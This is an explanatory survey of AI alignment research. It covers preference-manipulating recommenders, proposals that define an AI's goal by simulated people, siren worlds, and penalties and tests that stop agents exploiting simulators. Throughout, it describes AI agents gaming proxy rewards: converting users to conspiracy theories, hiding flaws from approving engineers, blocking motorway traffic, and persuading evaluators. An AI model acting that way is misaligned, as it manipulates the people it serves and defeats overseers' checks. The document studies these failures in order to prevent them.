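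In their main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. In his natural state, Bob values this at −100 and would never want it, even if he came to believe the theories. Once he believes them, he values each further exposure at +100 and wants them always. Current systems often score each action by the person's reaction at the time, which amounts to maximising

Σ R_{θₜ}(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁),

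where θₜ is the person's state at step t. If leaving Bob alone earns nothing, influencing him for ten steps earns −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. Influence pays whenever there are more than two steps. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks have roughly this objective.

A more realistic simulator can again make the agent's behavior worse. When the simulated Bob's preferences never change, the agent learns to leave him alone because every exposure scores −100. But the agent learns to convert him if his preferences change as a real person's would.

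Scoring everything by the person's initial state θ₀ removes this incentive but creates another. If Bob already believes the theories when training begins, the best policy is to keep showing them to him, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They give the example of a therapy chatbot trained in simulated conversations, using a model of what one user, Charlie, approves of at the start. If he approves of unhealthy patterns of thinking, the chatbot may encourage them, even though he might have come to question them on his own.

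Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best according to every state the person could reach. Bob's situation is ambiguous because in his natural state he favours never being shown the theories, while in his influenced state he favours always being shown them. The rewards and probabilities alone can't settle which state's preferences should count because, as the researchers point out, a different story with exactly the same numbers can make the influence look desirable. For example, a shy man might dread company until an assistant persuades him to join a choir, and then want to attend every rehearsal.

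The test for shared weaknesses therefore depends on when people answer. Bob objects if researchers explain everything to him beforehand, but approves if they ask him afterwards. Always asking beforehand doesn't solve the problem. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. He would endorse his assistant motivating him to become one, but would then dislike the life and regret the influence.

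Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for such cases, including one that rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. They found that each one either encourages undesirable influence or is so cautious that the best action in many situations is to do nothing. Making the agent consider only short-term rewards helps in some cases, because the agent no longer gains from converting Bob, but it creates incentives for other kinds of influence. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people usually manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of which version of a person to serve.

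Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that there is no fixed set of preferences for an AI to leave untouched, because people form preferences partly by using tools, talking to others and making choices. Schools and public health campaigns deliberately change what people want, often with good reason. Kanwal and Tran therefore want designers to regulate how an AI influences preferences over time. Among other things, people should endorse the changes on reflection, and the changes should rest on sound beliefs and not result from manipulation.

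This explains the apparent difference between Bob and the man in the choir better than a ban on influence does. But "endorse on reflection" brings back the original difficulty if the agent has also influenced how the person reflects. The condition about beliefs is more useful in practice, because researchers can check whether the agent told Bob something false without deciding which of his preferences should count. It doesn't cover an agent that changes people without saying anything false, for example by choosing which true stories they see.

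Kanwal and Tran also stress that asking people about their preferences can shape those preferences. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the probabilities are the same. They may likewise answer differently when told "the assistant encouraged you to buy" than when told "the assistant pressured you to buy". Developers who test for informed endorsement should therefore try several wordings, and ask both people the agent has influenced and similar people it has not. If the two groups disagree, collecting more answers won't show which group is right.

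## Proposals that define an AI's goal by simulating people

A shop that trains its assistant on simulated customers uses them as a substitute for real ones, and it can ask real customers whether the substitute was any good. Some theorists have proposed designs in which an AI's goal is defined as whatever certain simulated people would judge to be good. This would settle which version of a person should count, because the designers specify one version and the conditions under which it decides. But an AI that achieves a high score would then have done exactly what its designers asked, and any mistake would be in how they defined the goal.

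The general approach is called indirect normativity, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example by referring to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. The proposals are mathematical definitions, not working systems, and much of the debate is about whether an AI could follow them.

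### One person with unlimited time to think

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, offered what was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not think it was an adequate solution. The construction has three parts:

1. *The person.* Researchers record data about a real person, such as brain scans. H is the model of this person that an exhaustive search for a program explaining the data would find.
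2. *The environment.* H sits at T, an imaginary computer with unlimited speed and memory, and can run any program on it for as long as necessary.
3. *The output.* When H has finished thinking, the computation returns a number, U. The AI takes the action a with the highest expected value of U given a, written E[U | a].

People often describe the output as a utility function, which gives a value to every possible outcome. In the discussion of his summary, *Formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano explains that the process probably outputs only a single number. That number is fixed, like the trillionth digit of π, and perhaps nobody will ever calculate it. It can still depend on the AI's behaviour, because H can use the unlimited computer to simulate the AI and its surroundings, watch what it does, and choose the number accordingly.

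The AI only has to form reasonable beliefs about U, which it can do without running any of this. Anyone who understands the definition would guess that H would give a low number to an AI that tortures people, so an equally capable AI should guess the same and avoid torture.

One reader objected that people may rely on knowledge that the definition doesn't contain. Suppose the designers replaced the brain data with a cryptographic hash, a short code from which only an impossibly long search could recover the data. The definition would still pick out the same person and the same U. People who knew whose brain it was could still make their guess about torture, but an AI with only the code could not. A weak AI might be equally unable to make it from the raw scans. Christiano's side replied that the AI could ask people, or borrow their ways of predicting one another. This reply is stronger now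 than in 2012, since ordinary language models can predict that people object to torture. It remains unclear how an AI would connect such a prediction with a formal definition built from brain scans.

An AI that doesn't yet know what U rewards could also do damage while finding out. It might seize all the computing power it can, since resources help with almost any goal. A defender of the proposal replied that an AI clever enough to take over the world to learn what U rewards could probably also work out that it should do so without destroying anything. This assumes the AI understands enough about U before it becomes powerful.

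### What the simulated person might do

Other objections in *Formalizing value extrapolation* concern H's situation. A person locked in a box for life to answer one moral question might become resentful or mentally ill, and might answer wrongly out of spite. Christiano replies that someone with an unlimited computer would probably start by creating very pleasant surroundings. They could then create colleagues by copying themselves, simulating other people, or simulating whole worlds like Earth and taking people from there.

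This replaces one difficulty with another, because the first person has to found a society alone and keep it working for a very long time without its values going astray. One reader considered this far too hard for anyone. The same computer could also supply endless entertainment, and so a reason never to finish. Even a programming mistake could be disastrous, because a program that runs forever would leave U undefined. A limit of, say, a million years per program would catch most of these mistakes, but Christiano ultimately wants H to be able to run programs for any length of time.

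He also concedes that the situation itself could change H's values. Someone who finds an infinitely powerful computer on their desk will realise that they are hypothetical, and may then think differently about how much hypothetical people matter.

If H simulates the AI to see what it does, the AI might also try to behave in ways that persuade H to output a high number. One participant in the discussion therefore argued that H should accept no information from the AI until H has learned enough to do so safely. But H eventually has to look at the AI's behaviour, because otherwise U can't reward good behaviour. The design therefore delays the problem of persuasion until H is better prepared, but doesn't remove it.

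A more general complaint is that researchers might as well solve the philosophical problems themselves instead of handing them to imaginary copies. Christiano replies that people who face a possible catastrophe should concentrate on preventing it and leave whatever philosophy they can to someone with more time. He chose a precise definition partly so that critics could state precise objections, and they clearly have.

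### Everyone alive, with their present values

In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), Bill Hibbard proposes that an AI learn people's values, because people cannot write them down accurately. He compares this to machine translation, which improved when programs learned from large samples of real language instead of following rules that linguists wrote. The AI would use the judgements of everyone alive when it begins to act, as they are, without centuries of reflection.

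The design has two stages because learning values takes a powerful AI, and a powerful AI is unsafe until it has learned them. The first AI only observes people, including their conversations with many separate AIs of about human ability, which Hibbard assumes are safe. It then reports the program q that best explains its observations h, meaning the one that maximises

P(h | q) × 4^(−|q|),

where |q| is the length of the program in bits. The second factor favours short programs. A program that is ten bits longer must make the observations about a million times more probable to win. Hibbard proves that this first AI will report accurately and take no other action, since its report can't change observations that already exist. The proof says nothing about how well the program fits people in situations that the AI never observed, and the exhaustive search it uses would take far too long in practice.

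The second AI acts using the reported program as its model of the world, which includes a simulated version of every person. The AI could evaluate a possible future by asking the simulated people in it to rate their satisfaction from 0 to 1. Hibbard rejects this method because the AI would then gain by making people easier to satisfy.

His solution connects two copies of the model. One stands at the present and the other at the end of the possible future. The simulated person of today explores that future through sight and sound for a short time, and then rates it. Because the model is partly random, the person's rating u_d is an average over the possible answers, weighted by their probability. The value of the future is

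(1/N) × Σ f(u_d),

where the sum runs over all N people. The function f rises more steeply at low ratings, so the AI gains more by helping those who are worst off. For example, if f(x) = (3x − x²)/2, raising one person's rating from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.125 to the sum, while raising another's from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.065. The list of people is fixed too, so the AI can't gain by creating new people who are easily pleased.

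The AI's choice depends heavily on f. With the same example, a future that 90% of people rate 0.9 and the other 10% rate 0 is worth 0.85. A future that everyone rates 0.6 is worth 0.72, so the AI would choose to leave a tenth of humanity with the worst possible outcome. A more strongly curved f could reverse this choice. Whoever picks f therefore makes the moral decision about whether such a tradeoff is acceptable, without asking the simulated people.

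Fixing everyone's values at the start prevents the AI from converting people, but it leads to the lock-in that Carroll and colleagues describe, where an AI keeps serving preferences that people might have outgrown. Hibbard considers updating the values and the list of people periodically. He warns that this is also risky, because the existing proofs that an agent will not alter its goal don't apply to a goal that changes on schedule. An AI that plans with today's values might also try to keep people from changing their minds before the next update.

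Hibbard admits that he can't prove the design safe in general, that looking at a future differs from living in it, and that human values don't really fit the mathematics of utility functions. But he argues that every sane person would give human extinction almost the lowest possible rating, so the AI would never cause it. His conclusion follows only if the simulated people can tell that the future they are exploring leads to extinction.

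Eliezer Yudkowsky's earlier proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), was more ambitious. He wanted an AI to act on what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster and had become more like the people they want to be, as far as their wishes would then agree. Like Christiano, he appeals to improved judgement, and like Hibbard, he includes everyone. But he does not specify how to calculate these wishes, how much agreement is enough, or what the AI should do where people would still disagree. The later proposals can be read as attempts at parts of the missing procedure.

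### Futures that only look good

Stuart Armstrong named a problem that affects any AI that chooses futures by how people judge them. In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014), a siren world is a future that appears wonderful to whoever evaluates it and is in fact terrible. Someone could design one deliberately, but a strong enough search for attractive futures could also produce futures whose appeal has little to do with their quality, which Armstrong compares to the products of marketing. The argument can be set out as follows:

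1. The AI chooses the future that its evaluators rate highest among all those it considers.
2. The evaluators can examine only part of each future, so their ratings depend on how it appears to them.
3. Some bad futures appear better than every good one.
4. The AI's search is powerful enough to include at least one of these bad futures.

Therefore the AI chooses a bad future.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject at least one. The claim that some bad futures appear better than every good one is the least obvious. A general reason to believe it is that a good future has to satisfy two demands at once, being good and looking good, while a bad future can put everything into its appearance. If A(w) is how attractive a future w appears, W the set of all futures and G the set of good ones, then

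max of A(w) over W ≥ max of A(w) over G,

because G is part of W. The two sides are equal only if the best-looking future of all, or one that ties with it, is good. Evaluators with an excellent eye for quality might achieve that, but Armstrong's opponents need a reason to expect it.

In Hibbard's design, simulated people explore each future only briefly, so a future could delight them even though a slow disaster is under way in places they don't visit.

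If the AI's search is limited, it may not include a siren world. Another way to limit the search is to have the AI stop at the first future that passes inspection instead of looking for the one with the highest rating. The chance of choosing a siren world then equals the share of siren worlds among the futures that pass. If that share is one in a million, this is a considerable improvement over an exhaustive search, which would certainly find a siren world. However, nobody knows the share, and a future that merely passes may be much worse than the best one.

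Outside checks reveal some or all of what evaluators miss when they see only a future's appearance. These checks help if they draw on information that didn't influence the choice of future, such as a physical measurement that the simulated evaluators never saw. Asking real people to approve the chosen future adds little if they share the simulated people's weaknesses. The real people would need more time, better tools, or a chance to stop the AI as the future unfolds.

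Christiano's unlimited computer also provides a reply to the argument, because H could use it to examine a future in every detail for as long as necessary. But it would also let H search through more plans and arguments than anyone has ever considered. If H searches for the most convincing one, it may find something that convinces people without being true. Unlimited time helps only if H first works out how to search safely.

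Another reply is to have people evaluate actions instead of whole worlds. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano contrasts an AI that maximises U(w), the value of a whole world w, with one that maximises U′(a), the value that people would assign to an action a after idealised reflection. He leaves open whether the second is a satisfactory alternative. An AI whose actions are judged one at a time need not search complete futures for the most attractive one, which may make extreme cases rarer. But a single action can still look better than it is, especially if its effects appear much later.

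### Errors that no one outside can check

Siren worlds are a problem even if the simulated people are perfect copies. If the copies are imperfect, the AI's goal depends on people who never existed. Developers of chat assistants found the faults in their simulated users by comparing them with real ones. Nobody can make that comparison for Christiano's H, because no real person has ever had an unlimited computer and thousands of years to think.

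The existing evidence on simulated people is not encouraging here. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins predicted individuals poorly in new studies, and H's situation is far stranger than any survey. H is supposed to be a detailed model of a brain, not a language model with a description of someone's life, so it might be much more accurate. It would also need to be. Suppose that on one day in 10,000 H does something that the real person would not have done. The chance that this never happens in 100 years is

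0.9999^36,525 ≈ 2.6%.

A simulation's departure from the real person need not matter if most lines of thought eventually lead to similar conclusions. If the real person could live through the same century twice, small accidents would make those two lives differ as well. Supporters of indirect normativity hope that long reflection will bring the conclusions together, since people who keep thinking can notice and correct their mistakes.

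There are reasons to doubt that it would. A comment on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, a discussion of a later proposal, suggests that people's basic norms leave many of their moral views open, and that these views depend heavily on their surroundings and the competition for status. Some people may even want to protect their current views from further reflection. If that is right, H's conclusions could depend on which colleagues H happened to create in the first week. The commenter still likes Christiano's design because it assumes little about the nature of morality. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* observes that a goal of this form does assume that ethics is a matter of bringing about good outcomes.

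Finding H at all is also a technical problem. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, examines definitions that identify a person with the shortest program that reproduces the person's behaviour. If the universe follows simple deterministic laws, this program may describe the whole universe and then point to the person inside it. It would reproduce everything the person did without isolating the person from the rest of the world, so it is unclear what it would do if someone placed "the person" at an imaginary computer. The essay also considers a person whom another agent is simulating. That agent could match all the recorded behaviour and change the answers once the recording ends, and no test on the recorded data would reveal this.

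Inferring values from behaviour instead of asking H would not avoid the problem. A chess player who loses might be trying to win but playing badly, or might be trying to lose and succeeding. The moves fit both explanations, and choosing the simpler one doesn't reliably give the right answer.

A later design by Christiano, described in *Implementing our considered judgment*, keeps a real person involved. It assumes that a developer has a very powerful prediction program and wants a machine that correctly answers questions such as what the machine should do next. The machine asks the real person 1% of the time, at random, and otherwise predicts what that person would have said. The machine must not be able to predict when it will ask.

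If the machine repeats a mistake k times, the chance that at least one of them goes to the real person is 1 − 0.99^k. This is 63% for 100 repetitions and 95% for 300, but only 1% for a mistake that occurs once. Random checks therefore suit a machine that makes many small decisions and can correct itself after each. They offer little protection if a single wrong answer is catastrophic. They also work only for questions a living person can answer, so the developer loses some of the idealisation but gets a judgement that can be checked.

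### The case against modelling people at all

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argue that developers should consider building advanced AI with as little knowledge of people as possible. In one of their examples, an AI designs a public transport system for a new city. Engineers test it on data from invented cities, and it produces reasonable-looking designs with persuasive arguments for them. If the AI knows nothing about people, the engineers' approval is good evidence of quality, because the AI could hardly have produced a convincing design without producing a good one. That evidence is weaker if the AI has a model of human judgement, because it may have shaped the design to win approval.

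Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 5% of designs have a serious flaw and engineers overlook a tenth of these flaws. If the AI has no model of the engineers, they reject 4.5% of the designs and approve 0.5% that are flawed. An AI that can predict the engineers' reactions will change the designs they would have rejected. If it repairs the flaws, 0.5% of designs are still flawed, and the model of the engineers has done no harm. If it hides the flaws instead, 5% of designs are flawed. In both cases, the engineers approve every design and can't tell whether the AI repaired the flaws or hid them.

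The argument is especially strong when simulated judgement defines the goal, because the model of people then shapes every choice the AI makes and human approval can no longer serve as an independent check on the result. Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that an AI with a detailed model of people could use it to manipulate them. Experiments by Dezfouli and colleagues support that concern. In them, a program learned to steer people's choices by practising on a small model of those people.

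The main objection is that an AI needs a model of people to work out what they want. Doing without one may be acceptable for designing a better battery, where engineers can write down most of the requirements and measure the result. It is much less acceptable for advising patients or running a city, and even a transport system has to suit its passengers. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge this difficulty, and their proposal is best understood as advice to start with tasks that need little knowledge of people.

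Keeping knowledge of people out of an AI is also hard. If engineers repeatedly discard designs they dislike and keep the others, the surviving AI reflects their taste even though nobody gave it a model of them. Language models are an especially unpromising starting point because they learn from text that people wrote. Following the advice would therefore mean excluding most of today's general-purpose systems and giving up many of their abilities.

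### The moral standing of simulated people

A simulation detailed enough to make a person's moral decisions might also have experiences. If it does, creating it, making it suffer or switching it off could wrong the simulated person. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called such mistreatment "mind crime", and Kumar and Garrabrant count it among the reasons to avoid human models. Whether a computer program can have experiences is disputed. Functionalists hold that having a mind depends only on what a system's parts do, so a faithful simulation of a brain would be conscious. Others think that consciousness depends on the brain's physical material or structure, and that a program simulating these would not feel pain.

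Hibbard's design would raise this question on an enormous scale. If about eight billion simulated people rate each future, considering only 1,000 futures takes eight trillion simulated inspections. The futures also contain simulated people, and the AI has to model even the bad futures in enough detail for the raters to explore before it can reject them. If simulated people can suffer, the AI could cause terrible suffering even if it chooses a future in which no real person suffers.

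Christiano's AI could avoid much of this, because it only needs beliefs about U and never has to run H. But readers of *Formalizing value extrapolation* pointed out that in practice an AI might find that running people's minds is the best way to learn what they would decide. They also noticed a problem within the hypothetical, where H might look for colleagues by simulating whole worlds like Earth, complete with wars and diseases. A decent person would refuse to do this, so the design can't rely on H doing it.

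Less detailed simulations would reduce the moral risk, since predicting someone's answer to a question may not require reproducing their experience. But less detail would also make H's judgement less trustworthy in a situation that no one has ever been in. Another option is to simulate only volunteers and treat them well, but the person who volunteers is not the one who has to live in the simulation, and the simulated person may later want to withdraw.

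If simulated people do count, their interests may conflict with those of everyone else. One reader asked what would happen if H concluded that it is right to be selfish. H could then reward the AI for serving the simulated people instead of the living ones. Another feared that an AI giving both groups equal weight would neglect the living, because there could be far more simulated people and they might need fewer resources. Telling H to ignore its own interests would prevent this, but it would also decide in advance a moral question H was supposed to answer.

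## Keeping an agent from exploiting simulated people

Developers can make a simulator's errors harder to exploit during training, and they can check for exploitation afterwards. Many of the methods come from robotics or from training chat assistants on human ratings, so the evidence for them often comes from games or simulated evaluators rather than simulated customers.

### Several simulators and a penalty for disagreement

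A developer can build several simulators, for example by fitting them to different parts of the recordings or by starting from different language models, and let all of them score the agent. The reward is then

mean score − λ × spread,

where the spread is the standard deviation of the scores and λ sets the cost of disagreement. Researchers call this pessimism, because the agent earns less wherever the simulators disagree. Here is an invented example with five simulated customers and λ = 1:

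| Reply | Scores | Mean | Spread | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good ordinary reply | 7, 7, 6, 7, 8 | 7.0 | 0.6 | 6.4 |
| Trick that works on three customers | 10, 10, 10, 5, 5 | 8.0 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| Trick that works on all five | 9, 9, 9, 8, 10 | 9.0 | 0.6 | 8.4 |

Without the penalty, either trick would score higher than the good reply. With it, the trick that works on three customers no longer does, but the trick that works on all five still does.

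A penalty based on the spread among simulators always misses the error they share, because the spread measures only the part of their errors that differs. If the errors have standard deviation σ and correlation ρ = 0.3, the spread is about 0.84σ and the shared error is about 0.55σ. At ρ = 0.9, the spread falls to 0.32σ and the shared error rises to 0.95σ. The penalty therefore shrinks as the simulators' average becomes less trustworthy.

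Experiments with simulated evaluators are consistent with this. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated Gao and colleagues' set-up with several proxy models. Pessimistic scoring nearly eliminated the decline in best-of-n sampling, and with a small KL penalty it also prevented the decline in reinforcement learning. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles worked better when their members differed in pretraining, not only in fine-tuning. Some reward hacking remained even then because all the members made similar errors.

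Pessimism can thus reduce behaviour errors and judgement errors that only some simulators make. It doesn't help with a scoring gap, because every simulator feeds the same incomplete score. Nor does it help with a shared weakness, because accurate simulators agree about it. It also discourages useful new behaviour if the simulators disagree about that behaviour.

A related method, domain randomisation, varies the simulator's properties at random during training without penalising disagreement. It comes from robotics, and Liu and colleagues recommend it for language-model agents in their paper on the sim-to-real gap. Zeng and colleagues' high-temperature simulated customer, which made their agent more robust, is a mild version of this method. Randomisation helps only if the variation covers how real people behave, and a hundred personalities generated by one over-agreeable model may not include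 a customer who hangs up.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Another approach starts from a policy π₀ that already behaves acceptably, usually the model before reinforcement learning, and charges the agent for departing from it. The most common version maximises

E[reward] − λ × D(π‖π₀),

where D is the KL divergence between the two policies' choices of action, averaged over the situations the agent meets. For a single choice, the best policy under this objective is

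π(a) = π₀(a) × exp(R(a)/λ)/Z,

where R(a) is the proxy reward for action a and Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the original assistant uses a trick in 0.1% of its replies, the trick scores 10, and every other reply scores 1. The trained assistant uses the trick 89% of the time with λ = 1, 8% with λ = 2, and 2% with λ = 3. The penalty can limit the damage from all four sources of the gap, as long as the original policy rarely does the harmful thing. But it also limits real improvements, because a helpful habit with the same initial frequency and score would appear at the same rates as the trick. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training earlier.

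### Human-regularised play

A KL penalty can also make the simulated people more realistic. Researchers used it this way for Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players form and break alliances. An agent that practises only with copies of itself may settle on conventions that people don't share, as the self-trained agents in the cooking game did.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) studies a version of Diplomacy without conversation. The researchers first trained a human-like policy τ by having a network imitate recorded human games. In later practice games, each player maximised its expected result minus λ × D(π‖τ), where D measures how far the player's policy π is from τ. A simulated player just imitates people when λ is very large and only tries to win when λ = 0. Because real players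 differ in how carefully they plan, the researchers drew λ from a range of values.

These simulated players fall between the two kinds in Koster and colleagues' redistribution game, where some players imitated people and others only pursued their own earnings. They respond to incentives in situations that no recording covers, but they don't abandon human habits without a good reason. Using them addresses behaviour errors specifically.

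The researchers entered two agents in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants. Both agents scored higher on average than every person who played more than two games. However, Diplomacy has an exact score and the agent is supposed to beat the other players, so the result doesn't measure judgement errors or show whether people were better off. The method also needs many recorded games, and a simulated player that stays close to past human behaviour may still react wrongly to a rule that would change people's habits.

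### A penalty on the situations the agent reaches

Small changes in each action can add up. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a simulator of patients with diabetes. A policy gives slightly less insulin than the trusted one at each step, because the proxy reward counts the cost of insulin. Its actions remain similar, so the KL penalty is small, but the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range. In a long conversation, an assistant could similarly lead a customer into a new situation through replies that each look nearly normal.

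Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare where the policies end up. Let μ_π be the share of time, discounted in the usual way, that policy π spends in each combination of situation and action, and μ₀ the same for the trusted policy. They use the chi-squared divergence

χ² = E[μ_π/μ₀] − 1,

where the average is over what the new policy does. The agent maximises

J(π) − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²).

Here J is the average proxy reward, σ is its standard deviation under the trusted policy, and r is its correlation with the true reward under that policy. A better proxy needs a smaller penalty. If T and P are the increases in true and proxy reward over the trusted policy, each measured in its own standard deviations, the researchers prove that

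T ≥ (P − √((1 − r²)χ²))/r.

To see why, we can standardise both rewards and write the proxy as r times the true reward plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward under the trusted policy. The remainder has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). Moving to a new policy can change the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ², so the remainder can account for at most √((1 − r²)χ²) of the proxy gain, and any further gain must come from the true reward.

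The chi-squared divergence penalises an agent much more heavily than KL does for entering situations that the trusted policy rarely reached. If the trained agent spends half its time in situations that the trusted policy reached 0.1% of the time, the KL divergence is about 2.8 and √χ² is about 16. If the trusted policy had reached those situations a thousand times less often, the KL divergence would be only 6.2, but √χ² would be 500. The chi-squared penalty also closes the loophole that Kwa and colleagues found for heavy-tailed errors, provided that σ is finite. A policy that gains c in average proxy reward must have √χ² of at least c/σ, whereas its KL divergence may be close to zero.

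No one can calculate χ² directly for a large network, so Laidlaw and colleagues train another network to distinguish the new policy's situations from the trusted policy's, and lower the reward wherever the two are easy to tell apart. They tested this in several simulators, including the pandemic simulator from the study by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, with the proxy reward that ignored political cost. Another simulator had a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers, and rewarded average speed instead of short journey times. Without a penalty, the self-driving cars learned to block the entrances to a motorway so that traffic already on it could move freely.

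The table gives median true rewards, and higher is better. The traffic and diabetes figures are in thousands. For the chat assistant, a large reward model defines the true reward. The assistant writes single replies, so in its case a penalty on situations is the same as a penalty on actions.

| Training | Pandemic | Traffic | Diabetes | Chat assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy only | −12.26 | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
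| Proxy reward, no penalty | −29.57 | −57.38 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −12.20 | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty on situations and actions | −11.17 | −1.15 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −2.65 | −0.93 | −43.4 | – |

Both penalties prevented the collapse. In the diabetes simulator, training with the χ² penalty achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulator it achieved only 11%, presumably because good public policies are very different from the trusted one.

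The figures are for the best penalty size the researchers tried for each method, which they could identify because they knew the true reward. A developer doesn't know the true reward, and also needs data from real people to estimate r. Like the theorem of Skalse and colleagues, this one does not cover behaviour errors. If real customers react differently from simulated ones, the assistant will reach different situations with them from those it was penalised for in training.

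### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method that limits harm without estimating how good the proxy is. A *quantiliser* ranks everything the trusted policy might do by proxy reward and keeps the top fraction q, measured by the trusted policy's own probabilities. It then picks at random from that fraction, in proportion to those probabilities. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem with an agent whose task is to win money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

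For any kind of harm c ≥ 0,

E[c under the quantiliser] ≤ (1/q) × E[c under the trusted policy].

The bound holds because discarding the rest of the options makes each remaining one at most 1/q times as likely as before. With q = 10%, expected harm can increase at most tenfold. The bound covers all four sources of the gap because c is the harm to real people and the proof doesn't require the ranking to be accurate.

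The earlier example with the rare fault shows how to choose q. One candidate assistant in 1,000 used a trick that always scored 10 with the simulated customer but had a true value of −5. Quantilising over the candidates gives these results:

| Fraction q | Chance of picking the trick | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.2 |
| 2.5% | 4% | 1.4 |
| 0.2% | 50% | −1.3 |
| 0.1% | 100% | −5.0 |

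A quantiliser is safe only if the developer roughly knows how often the trusted policy does harm, and learning that here would require testing thousands of candidates on real people. The quantiliser's bound on harm is of little use if even a tenfold increase over the trusted policy's harm would be unacceptable.

The bound also applies only to one complete choice, such as which candidate to use. If an assistant quantilises each of five replies separately with q = 10%, a harmful conversation could become up to 10⁵ = 100,000 times as likely. Ranking whole conversations avoids this, and a developer can approximate it by fine-tuning an assistant only on the highest-scoring tenth of recorded conversations. The resulting assistant will rarely do anything the recorded one never did, which makes both new exploits and new useful behaviour unlikely.

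### Testing on a held-out simulator

A policy's score on the simulator that trained it is weak evidence of whether the policy exploits that simulator. *Robust Evaluation Matrix* (Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill, 2017) addresses this problem for programs that choose a pupil's next exercise. Developers usually fit a model of how pupils learn, find the best teaching policy for that model, and use the same model to predict how much the policy will help. The paper instead proposes a table with a row for each teaching policy and a column for each of several student models, including models not used to design the policies. A new policy deserves a trial if it beats the existing one in most columns.

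In their first case study, on a tutoring program for fractions, the model behind a new adaptive policy predicted a considerable improvement, but the policy did no better than the alternatives in a trial with real students. The other student models did not agree on the improvement, so the matrix could have warned the researchers beforehand. In their second case, a concept-learning task from earlier work, the matrix supported policies that did help people. Two cases, both examined after the results were known, can't show how often such warnings are right.

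Simulators can be equally accurate and still disagree about individuals. *EVOL* (2026), a paper on choosing the order of a student's lessons, tested policies on four neural networks they had not been run on before. These had the same design as the original simulator but different random starting points and training subsets. All five networks predicted recorded answers about equally well, scoring 0.700 to 0.708 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the new networks' rankings of what a student had mastered had a correlation of only 0.62 with the original's, and the policies' results dropped across methods. A simulator can evidently predict well on average and still leave a policy plenty of room to fit its peculiarities. But a new random start doesn't remove errors that come from the shared design, so even a policy that had passed this test could fail with real students.

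A more demanding test uses simulators built by different groups. The tutor in *PEARL* (2026) scored 11.0 to 14.9 points higher than the model it started from with each of three simulated students, two of which used student components from other projects. This makes it less likely that the tutor only learned one student's habits. But the score measures the quality of the tutoring, not what a pupil can do afterwards. If the measure is flawed in the same way for all three students, the tutor will still pass the test.

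Held-out simulators thus mainly reveal behaviour errors that the simulators don't share. To reveal judgement errors, the developer also has to change the judge. Suh and colleagues used new judges only in the separate benchmark, not in the held-out simulator test that exposed the role-play assistant's weakness. A failure is more informative than a pass, although a good agent can also fail because the held-out simulator is poor.

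A held-out simulator also becomes less reliable as a test when a developer repeatedly uses it to choose between versions of an assistant. If the developer tries 100 versions and keeps the one that scores best, the simulator's errors have influenced the choice, and the optimiser's curse applies again. The developer then needs another simulator, or real people, for the final test.

### Checking against recorded people

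Recordings of real people can serve as a test without a new trial if the old system sometimes varied its choices at random. Suppose it gave student i exercise aᵢ with probability π₀(aᵢ), and the student's result was rᵢ. To estimate how a new policy π would do, a developer can give more weight to students who happened to get the exercises it would choose:

Σ wᵢrᵢ/Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = π(aᵢ)/π₀(aᵢ).

*Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) compares this estimate with a student model's prediction. In one dataset, the existing teaching policy scored 0.641. The student model predicted 0.787 for a new policy, but the estimate from the weighted recordings was only 0.537. The new policy assigned harder exercises, and the student model seems to have predicted gains that the recordings didn't support.

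This doesn't prove that the new policy is worse. The old system had assigned only a narrow range of difficulties, so few recorded students had received difficulties like those the new policy would assign, and an estimate that depends on a few students is unreliable. If the old system never made a certain choice, π₀ is zero for that choice and the recordings can't evaluate it. The check is therefore weakest for the unusual behaviour that is most likely to exploit a simulator.

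### Correcting an estimate with human data

A small amount of new human data can correct a large simulation. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). Suppose a developer shows an assistant's conversations to 10,000 simulated people, and 72% of them approve. For 200 randomly chosen cases, the developer also asks a real person, which gives 200 matched pairs. In these pairs, 71% of the simulated people approve but only 60% of the real ones. The corrected estimate is

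72% + (60% − 71%) = 61%.

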